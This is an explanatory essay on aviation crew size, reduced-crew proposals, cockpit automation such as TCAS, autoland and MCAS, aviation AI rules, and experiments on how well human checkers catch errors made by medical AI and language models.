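The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. The crew-related rates are more relevant, and on these two-person crews did slightly better per departure and worse per hour. The task force gave more weight to the per-departure rate because most accidents happen near airports.

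The rates per departure imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the rate for three-person crews to nearly 40% above it.

Some of the evidence favoured ALPA. In 37% of the voluntarily reported near collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first, about the share expected if all three were equally good lookouts. This figure does not show how often the two pilots alone would have seen the other aircraft too late. Two-person crews also probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, but the task force would not draw firm conclusions from voluntary, unverified reports.

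It concluded that two-person and three-person crews had "statistically indistinguishable safety records" and that a third person on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The accident data showed only that any safety advantage of a third person was too small or too uncertain to detect. But two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, so a large safety disadvantage would probably have shown up in the data.

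ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the verdict. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. The union was also in a weak position to keep opposing them. Many of its members flew two-person jets, one airline after another had been removing the third pilot from the 737, and ALPA had conceded to the task force that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. By the end of 1983, 227 airlines were flying 2,457 two-crew jets, up from 10 airlines and 39 jets in 1965, according to Flight Safety Foundation (1989).

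### Two ways to fly with fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) how it might regulate reduced-crew operations, which would need only one pilot at the controls for some or all of a flight. EASA commissioned a study of two versions of these operations.

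In "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In "single-pilot operations", there is only one pilot from take-off to landing.

The one-pilot cruise is the more immediate proposal. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone while the other slept, two might be enough for some flights that now need three. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems could make up for the absent pilot. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus set out plans that included simpler controls, more help with equipment failures, and ways to manage a drowsy or incapacitated pilot.

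Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under current European guidance, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. The one-pilot cruise would last 120 to 150 minutes at a time. It would give pilots more chances to rest, but the study could not establish whether they would be less tired overall.

The financial case is also uncertain. Assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same, the researchers expected no economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, so savings seem to depend on EASA relaxing those limits as well as the two-pilot rule.

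### "Equivalent level of safety"

EASA required the new operations to have at least an "equivalent level of safety", meaning they had to be as safe overall as flying with two pilots. They could be riskier in one respect if they were safer in another. For instance, an alarm that detects a fainting pilot could offset part of the risk of having nobody in the next seat.

EASA's test is stricter than asking whether the risk is acceptable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, defines safety as keeping risk at or below an acceptable level, as quoted in ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*. By that definition, a flight with one pilot could be slightly more dangerous than today's flights and still be safe enough, but EASA's test would not allow it.

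The burden of proof is on whoever wants a smaller crew, so the second pilot stays if the evidence is inconclusive. A manufacturer must show that its proposed crew can control the aircraft, navigate, communicate and manage the aircraft's systems in every phase of flight. American certification rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also list the incapacitation of a crew member among the factors to consider wherever operating rules require two pilots.

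In 1981, by contrast, inconclusive evidence favored the two-pilot crew. The FAA had already certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots, so the pilots' union, ALPA, had to show that a third would make the plane safer, and it could not do so from the accident record.

Airliners with one pilot have no such record, and building one would take a long time. American jets in the 1970s had fewer than one fatal accident per million departures. By the rule of three, airlines would need about three million one-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show that the new rate was also below one per million. They could not make those flights without permission to fly with one pilot. The FAA faced the same difficulty in the 1960s, when it certified the first two-pilot jets based on workload, before they had an accident record.

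### What the European study found

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) carried out the study with the German Aerospace Centre and the consultancy Deep Blue. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed about 6,300 people from the European pilot community. They also ran two sets of experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator on fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep, and one in an A350 simulator on normal flights and emergencies. The researchers then compared what two pilots would do with what one could do alone in a list of situations, from talking to air traffic control to a fire on board.

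On a night flight with the captain asleep in the rest area and the co-pilot alone at the controls, somebody has to notice if the co-pilot becomes confused or unresponsive. In a 1971 simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average, and at most four minutes, to detect subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would arrive an average of seven and a half minutes after the problem began, and might not recognise it. Cargo flights usually have no attendants. Sensors can track a pilot's eyes or heart rate, but the researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and they expected pilots to reject intrusive ones.

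The companion report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), gives American figures that show how much a second pilot can matter. Between 1980 and 1989, pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely each time. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Few of the other differences between charter aircraft and airliners matter much when the only pilot is unconscious.

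Fatigue is a more ordinary danger. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping captain is a less useful backup than a colleague in the next seat. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The experiments therefore required the returning pilot to wait 15 minutes before acting or taking part in decisions. Most participants in the emergency experiment had difficulty doing this, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. A captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to sit and watch, and may overestimate how alert they are.

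If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping captain would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

Crews in the study also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a one-pilot period. This is reassuring, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test how a lone pilot would handle it.

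A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one exercise, a pilot dealing alone with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A single error doesn't show how often this would happen, but it illustrates why the researchers worried about losing cross-checking, for which they had found no adequate replacement. Software can check some predictable tasks, but a pilot who checks their own decision may repeat the same mistake.

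Even toilet breaks are a problem, because the pilot flying would have to stay belted in for up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average. If the pilot could not wait, a colleague who had just woken up would be alone at the controls.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the one-pilot cruise. They did not estimate how many more accidents, if any, it would cause. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. At least one of the experiments also had few participants. These gaps weaken the study as evidence that the one-pilot cruise is dangerous, but they do not help the manufacturers meet EASA's test, since the missing details were theirs to provide.

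### One pilot from take-off to landing

Single-pilot operations would be harder still to justify, because there would be no second pilot resting on board who could take over. Near the ground, a system would have to detect an incapacitated pilot almost instantly and then land the aircraft safely. Some small aircraft already have automatic landing for emergencies. Rutten and colleagues point out that an airliner with one pilot would, in practice, have to be able to fly itself.

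The pilot would then be there mainly to make decisions when something unexpected happened. This is an awkward job because the pilot spends hours monitoring, may suddenly face a crisis, and has fewer chances to practise flying by hand.

The second pilot could instead work from the ground. The airline would save no pilots if each flight had its own person on the ground throughout, but if one person watched several flights, two of those flights might need help at once. Either arrangement would need a radio link that is reliable and secure against attack.

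Single-pilot flying is already legal in some small aircraft. The researchers explain that regulators accept a lower level of safety for these aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, so experience with them does not show that single-pilot flying meets the standard for airliners.

### The unions' campaign

In June 2023, pilots' unions launched "Safety Starts with 2", a worldwide campaign against reducing the minimum crew. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) describes joint work with the international pilots' federation and the European Cockpit Association, whose slogan is "One Means None".

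Some of the campaign's statistics prove less than the unions suggest. Cleared to Dream's white paper *Reduced Crew Operations* estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not end in an accident, and it credits this to teams of at least two pilots. But airliners already carry at least two pilots, so the figure cannot show how often one pilot alone would have prevented an accident. The European study's evidence on detecting incapacitation is much more relevant.

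The unions are also protecting jobs, since one-pilot cruise is meant to use fewer pilots on long flights. ALPA's history, particularly the fourth crew member with nothing to do, gives some grounds for suspecting its motives. Still, McLucas and colleagues thought it as mistaken to attribute the union's position only to job security as to attribute the airlines' only to profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Pilots who flew in crews of three doubted that two were as safe, while those who flew in crews of two saw no difference. Pilots' confidence in two-person crews today is therefore weak evidence against one-person crews, even if it is sincere.

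Researchers on the European study consulted both sides, including pilots' unions, the airlines' association, Airbus and other manufacturers, as well as ICAO and the FAA (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). The public had less opportunity to question the researchers. EASA considered the subject so sensitive that it kept them away from public conferences, and the final event, originally planned as public, was restricted to 28 participants.

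### EASA's plan to start with two pilots

After the study, EASA turned to a "smart cockpit" with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use this technology with two pilots, and EASA would consider new ways of operating only if it proved its safety benefit there. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already signalled this approach in its January 2025 safety plan, five months before the final reports.

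The plan would solve part of the evidence problem. With two pilots on board, an airline could count how often an alertness monitor raised a false alarm or failed to detect drowsiness that the other pilot had noticed. The airline would learn much less about how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, or how well a crew recovers when an alarm wakes one of them. Much of that evidence would still have to come from simulators.

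Airbus has been developing advanced cockpit automation called Dragonfly. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that, without support from regulators, such projects may not get beyond research for some years. In the United States, the Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA study, conducted with the FAA, that compared pilots' actions in three crew configurations. The study's long-term aim was to identify automation that could help two-pilot crews and eventually make smaller crews possible.

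In ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (May 2026), the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, credited "extraordinary pressure" from pilots for EASA's change of direction. The pressure may have helped, but the study also gave EASA technical reasons to wait. Ambrosi remained opposed to removing a pilot, even if the change was called a "smart cockpit". EASA's plan keeps both pilots for now, but if the technology works, the plan would also give manufacturers some of the evidence they need to ask for a one-pilot cockpit.

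## Aircraft systems that act without or against the pilot

Pilots' unions have kept two pilots in the airliner cockpit, but they have accepted systems that take over particular tasks. Regulators approve these systems one function at a time, so pilots may have to follow one system's commands but be free to switch off another on the same aircraft. Most of these systems have made flying safer, but Boeing's MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

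### Collision avoidance

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and large aircraft carry a collision avoidance system in case that fails. The usual one, TCAS II, sends out radio signals about once a second, and nearby aircraft's transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. The software then estimates the time left before the aircraft meet:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed.

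Above 20,000 feet, the system alerts the pilots to nearby traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also too close in height, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots should start to respond within five seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two computers exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

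On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), illustrate the calculation. The aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles a second, which left 35 seconds. The Tupolev's system issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's an advisory to descend.

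Seven seconds before the collision-avoidance system issued its advisories, a controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev to descend. Its copilot pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

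The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens ten feet apart, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephones, and a German controller who saw the danger called three times without getting through. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

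The Tupolev's crew had not clearly broken a rule. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but elsewhere required pilots to follow it. Procedures from ICAO, the UN aviation body, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to avoid a collision. In Japan the year before, a Boeing 747 crew had also obeyed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS advised them to climb. They narrowly missed another airliner, and nine people were seriously injured.

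ICAO strengthened its procedures from November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the current European rule, which Britain also applies. Pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for separating the aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.

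It makes sense to rank the machine above the controller for those few seconds because the controller's radar picture updates only every 4 to 10 seconds. Whether climbing is safe also depends on what the other crew is about to do, which the two computers have already coordinated.

Pilots had wanted something like this from the start. The American pilots' union, ALPA, told Congress in 1992 that it wanted a last-resort system whose warnings pilots would follow "in a mandatory sense", while controllers remained responsible for keeping traffic apart. The later rule reduced pilots' discretion, but it also took authority from controllers, who belong to another profession.

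Near-collisions are too rare to provide much evidence, so engineers test the software on large numbers of simulated encounters. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measures the software's benefit by dividing the risk of collision when aircraft use it by the risk when they don't. For the current version of TCAS II, this ratio is 4.9%, so the software removes about 95% of the risk. The remaining risk includes collisions that the system itself would cause. This much risk is acceptable only because the system acts after other protections have failed.

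In practice, the performance of TCAS depends most on how pilots respond, and Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found from European radar recordings that they often respond incorrectly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. Compliance was much better when measured 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a EUROCONTROL figure of 58.7% correct responses.

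Engineers have responded by making the system depend less on pilots obeying it. The latest version of TCAS II checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If one crew flies the wrong way, the system can reverse the other crew's advisory, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. The pilots can leave it on and watch, or fly by hand. The international federations of pilots and controllers, IFALPA and IFATCA, jointly advise crews who have this function to keep the autopilot connected and monitor it closely. IFALPA gives this advice even though it has campaigned against removing a pilot from the cockpit.

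Some other warnings take priority over collision avoidance. Pilots must respond first to a warning that the aircraft is about to stall. A warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground suppresses resolution advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends. False satellite-navigation signals can therefore disable the advisories by setting off a ground warning at cruising altitude.

### Landing in fog

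A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers in June 1965. Fog often closed British airports, and airlines wanted to land when pilots could not see the runway. An automatic landing system follows two radio beams, one marking the runway's centreline and the other the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground, and in the last 50 feet or so the system raises the nose and reduces power. Many aircraft can then steer themselves along the runway.

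An airliner 100 feet up on its final descent has about nine seconds before touchdown. A pilot who cannot see the runway may be unable to take over safely in that time, so the automatic landing system has to handle its own faults. The simpler "fail-passive" design compares two channels and disconnects if they disagree, leaving the aircraft steady enough for the pilot to climb away. A "fail-operational" design can continue the landing after a fault, for example by using three channels and ignoring one that disagrees with the other two. Regulators require a fail-operational design for landings in the thickest fog.

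The crew set up the automatic landing system, decide whether to attempt the landing and watch for faults. If the system loses the redundancy it needs above a set height, often 100 or 200 feet, they must abandon the approach. Below that height, they may let the remaining channels complete the landing. They can disconnect the system or climb away at any time.

Permission to land automatically covers the airport as well as the aircraft and crew, since extra autopilot channels don't help if they all follow the same bad signal. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft well clear of the radio beams that guide the landing. In 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landing automatically at Munich ran off the runway after a departing aircraft disturbed the centreline beam. Nobody was hurt. The fog precautions were not in force because the weather was good enough.

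In the 1960s British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Nobody could make that many test landings, so engineers calculated the chance of failure from the failure rates of individual parts and simulated landings in different winds. They used a much smaller number of real landings to check the simulations.

### Garmin's emergency landing

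An airliner's automatic landing needs a crew to choose a runway and prepare the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first certified in 2020 for small aircraft, can do both itself. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start automatically. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, and brakes to a stop. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

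Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that a twin-engine King Air from Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated by itself. The two pilots were conscious and put on oxygen masks. They left the system on because the flying conditions were complex, and it landed the plane safely near Denver. According to King Air Magazine, the owner had added Autoland to the 1984 aircraft only that February.

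One success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that worked only one time in 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The flight also did not test Autoland with everyone on board unable to fly, since two pilots were watching.

If a lone pilot collapses, the plane will probably crash without intervention, so even an imperfect system could save lives. The standard should be higher for a system that takes over without being asked, because a false alarm would take control from a healthy pilot. Garmin limits that danger by making the takeover obvious and easy to cancel.

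### One failure in a billion hours

Airliner regulations in the United States and Europe require that catastrophic system failures, those that would probably destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one per billion flight hours or less. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different potentially catastrophic failures and divided the total among them:

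1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Engineers reach such low failure rates through redundancy. If one channel fails once in 100,000 hours and a second fails independently at the same rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of failures disable both channels, the rate rises to about once in ten million hours, 100 times worse than the target.

Software is harder to fit into this calculation because it does not wear out. It fails in situations its designers handled wrongly, and its copies will usually fail in the same way. Regulators therefore require developers to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test the program's decisions, rather than provide a failure rate for the code. The checks are strictest where an error could be catastrophic.

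Testing alone could not show that a system meets the target of at most one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours.

### MCAS and the pilot's assumed reaction

Boeing mounted larger engines further forward on the 737 MAX than on earlier 737s. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It activated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

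An early version of MCAS acted only if the aircraft also registered high acceleration. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it removed that condition and raised the maximum tail movement on each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor kept giving wrong readings, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

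Pilots could counter MCAS with thumb switches on the control column or by cutting power to the tail motor. Pulling back on the column did not stop it, although this did interrupt other automatic tail movements. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews were expected to override a system they did not know existed.

Boeing's safety analysis allowed a single sensor because the company rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. This rating depended on pilots reacting correctly within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

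In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read 21 degrees too high on two consecutive flights. On the first, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who switched off the tail motor and completed the journey. The next day's crew did not know about MCAS, the software that was moving the tail, and countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that pilots had not countered the tail movement as consistently as Boeing had assumed.

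Five months later an Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it played a part but said the Ethiopian report had neglected the crew's performance.

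The American board had already criticised Boeing's simulator tests for reproducing the tail movement but not the alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off. Boeing's test pilots therefore faced a much simpler problem than the crews did.

MCAS shows a weakness in the one-in-a-billion target. Engineers must first decide how serious a failure is, and if they make a mistaken assumption about pilots, they can put a catastrophic failure into a category that requires less protection. In November 2020 the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service with a redesigned MCAS. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

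### Learned models and Europe's AI rules

Fixed logic suits this kind of proof because engineers can state what each part should do and check that it does. A learned model, such as a neural network, depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement. A network that recognises runways from camera images would also be hard to specify, since nobody can list every combination of light, rain and markings that might appear. It could pass a million test images and still fail more often than the target allows.

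Adding more networks may not help much, because networks trained on similar images might all miss the same unusual runway. A more promising design uses a learned model for a difficult task and simpler, conventional software to reject unsafe outputs, though this works only where engineers can define what is unsafe.

A newer collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa, lies between hand-written rules and learned models. Its designers assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and an optimisation program calculates the best advisory for each situation. The aircraft stores these advisories in a fixed table, so engineers can test the same logic it will use in flight. In European simulations in which pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer than TCAS II, and overall it issued about 60% fewer advisories. The European Commission (2025) accepted it as an alternative to TCAS II.

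The European regulator EASA classifies AI systems into three levels. At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by suggesting an airport for a diversion. At Level 2, a person and the system work as a team, and the system may carry out some of the tasks. At Level 3, the system decides and acts with little or no human supervision.

EASA proposed its first rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the rules are meant to prepare for assistance and teaming, the first two of EASA's AI levels. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain current safety. It sets general requirements, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal in 2026.

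Some requirements address problems that older automation hardly raised. For example, EASA wants Level 2 systems to pose no risk of manipulating users or making them attached to the system. If a system works with a pilot like a colleague, the pilot could trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

*AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) describes as uncompromising the position that IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, set out in a joint paper. They hold that AI should support human decisions in aviation and not replace them. IFALPA also tells pilots to obey resolution advisories, so it cannot object to every machine that overrules a person. But an advisory deals with one immediate danger, and pilots can refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft. Choosing a diversion airport, by contrast, means weighing weather, fuel, runway length and perhaps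 a sick passenger. An AI that only suggested an airport would count as support, yet a busy crew might have no time to consider another.

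## How well human checkers catch machine errors

Most of these arrangements rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Radiologists sign reports, lawyers sign filings and pilots watch the autopilot. Mostly in medicine, researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them software that is sometimes wrong. People usually catch some of its errors, but they can also make mistakes they would have avoided by working alone.

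### The arithmetic of checking

The share of cases in which a machine's mistake gets through is its error rate multiplied by the chance that the checker misses the error, as with the tumours that both software and radiologist missed in the first section's example. If software is wrong in 2% of cases and the checker misses 20% of its errors, 0.4% of cases end up wrong. If the checker comes to trust the software and misses 60%, 1.2% end up wrong, although the software is no worse than before. Even if the software's error rate were then halved, 0.6% would still end up wrong, which is more than the original 0.4%. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS failed partly because the company expected too much of the pilots who had to correct the system's errors.

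A checker's miss rate in ordinary work is a poor guide to how many of a machine's errors they will miss, because those errors are not a random sample of cases. If a radiologist misses 10% of plain tumours and 70% of faint ones, and one tumour in six is faint, the radiologist misses 20% overall. But if half of the tumours that the software misses are faint, the radiologist will miss 40% of the software's misses, even when just as attentive. Better software could raise that rate, because if it finds all the plain tumours, only faint ones will be left for the radiologist to catch.

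Checkers also change answers that were right. The errors left after checking are

m × u + (1 − m) × v,

where m is the machine's error rate, u is the share of its errors that the checker misses, and v is the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. With m at 2% and u at 20%, checking removes 1.6 errors per 100 cases, so a checker who spoils more than about 1.6% of the correct answers does more harm than good. If the machine is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.16%. (This counts all errors equally, whereas a screening programme would accept several needless recalls to find one more cancer.)

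### Radiologists with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, presented as the output of new AI software but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

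That is a very large effect, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. Nothing depended on the answers, and software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment also compared films that had right suggestions with films that had wrong ones, so harder films may account for part of the gap.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with commercial software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when using the software.

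The experiment also included 14 healthy women whose films the software had wrongly marked as suspicious. Even without seeing the marks, the readers correctly cleared only 21% of these films, so whatever misled the software seems to have misled them too. With the software they cleared 39%, even though its marks were wrong. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on a healthy woman's film when working alone, but only two did with the software. Its marks on that film had suspicion scores of just 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

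Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though each group made only 30 such readings. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level were equally likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly made a film look less suspicious. Experts can examine and reject a false mark, but they have no reason to look again when a mark is missing.

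### When people distrust the machine

Radiologists can also be more sceptical of software than of each other. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with marks made by a first reader that was either a radiologist or AI. The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI. Telling the second readers whether they were checking a person or AI made corrections about 40% more common.

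Most of the extra corrections removed false alarms, and they did not make up for the AI's larger number of mistakes. Final decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers also rejected 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

Rejecting correct answers was a bigger problem in a study of British breast screening, where arbitrators settle disagreements between two readers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's software. Pairs of readers then arbitrated. If a flag from either the first reader or the software had been enough, 11.8% of women without cancer would have been recalled. Arbitration cut this to 3.2%.

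But the arbitrators also overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. In the real programme, doctors found 80 of these cancers only later, between screening rounds or at the next one, so the software had offered a chance to find them early. The arbitrators sometimes had reason to overrule it. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the tumour's position, the software had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. After arbitration, the software and one reader did about as well as two readers, but much of the software's advantage on early cancers was gone.

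### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. Participants judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI model. Half the images had a ten-second time limit.

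Of 560 estimates made with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 changed from wrong to right. The AI still brought people's estimates closer to the truth on average. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some answers might have changed anyway.

The researchers call 38 out of 560 a 7% rate of automation bias, and similar studies in other medical fields have found 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is lower than the checker's miss rate and should not be used as that rate in the formula above.

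There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. A ten-second timer is a crude substitute for a pathologist's real time pressure, which comes from the number of slides still waiting.

How far people moved towards the AI can be measured as

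|final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI's|).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. In this example, splitting the difference moves the patient's sample across the 25% line, though it is often sensible to do so. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a checker's confidence is not much of a safeguard.

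### Doctors and lawyers using language models

Checking a written diagnosis or legal argument can take as long as producing one, while checking a mark on an image takes a few seconds. People also seem to check written work less well. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it must have ignored or failed to obtain a lot of good advice, though the trial did not establish why.

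*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the opposite failure. In Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. If the other three cases were unaffected, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect, but it clearly did not prevent it.

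These results fit a wider pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell on tasks that involved making decisions and improved on tasks that involved creating things such as text. Adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better. The formula for errors after checking would predict this, since a very accurate machine makes few errors for a checker to fix and gives many correct answers that the checker might wrongly change.

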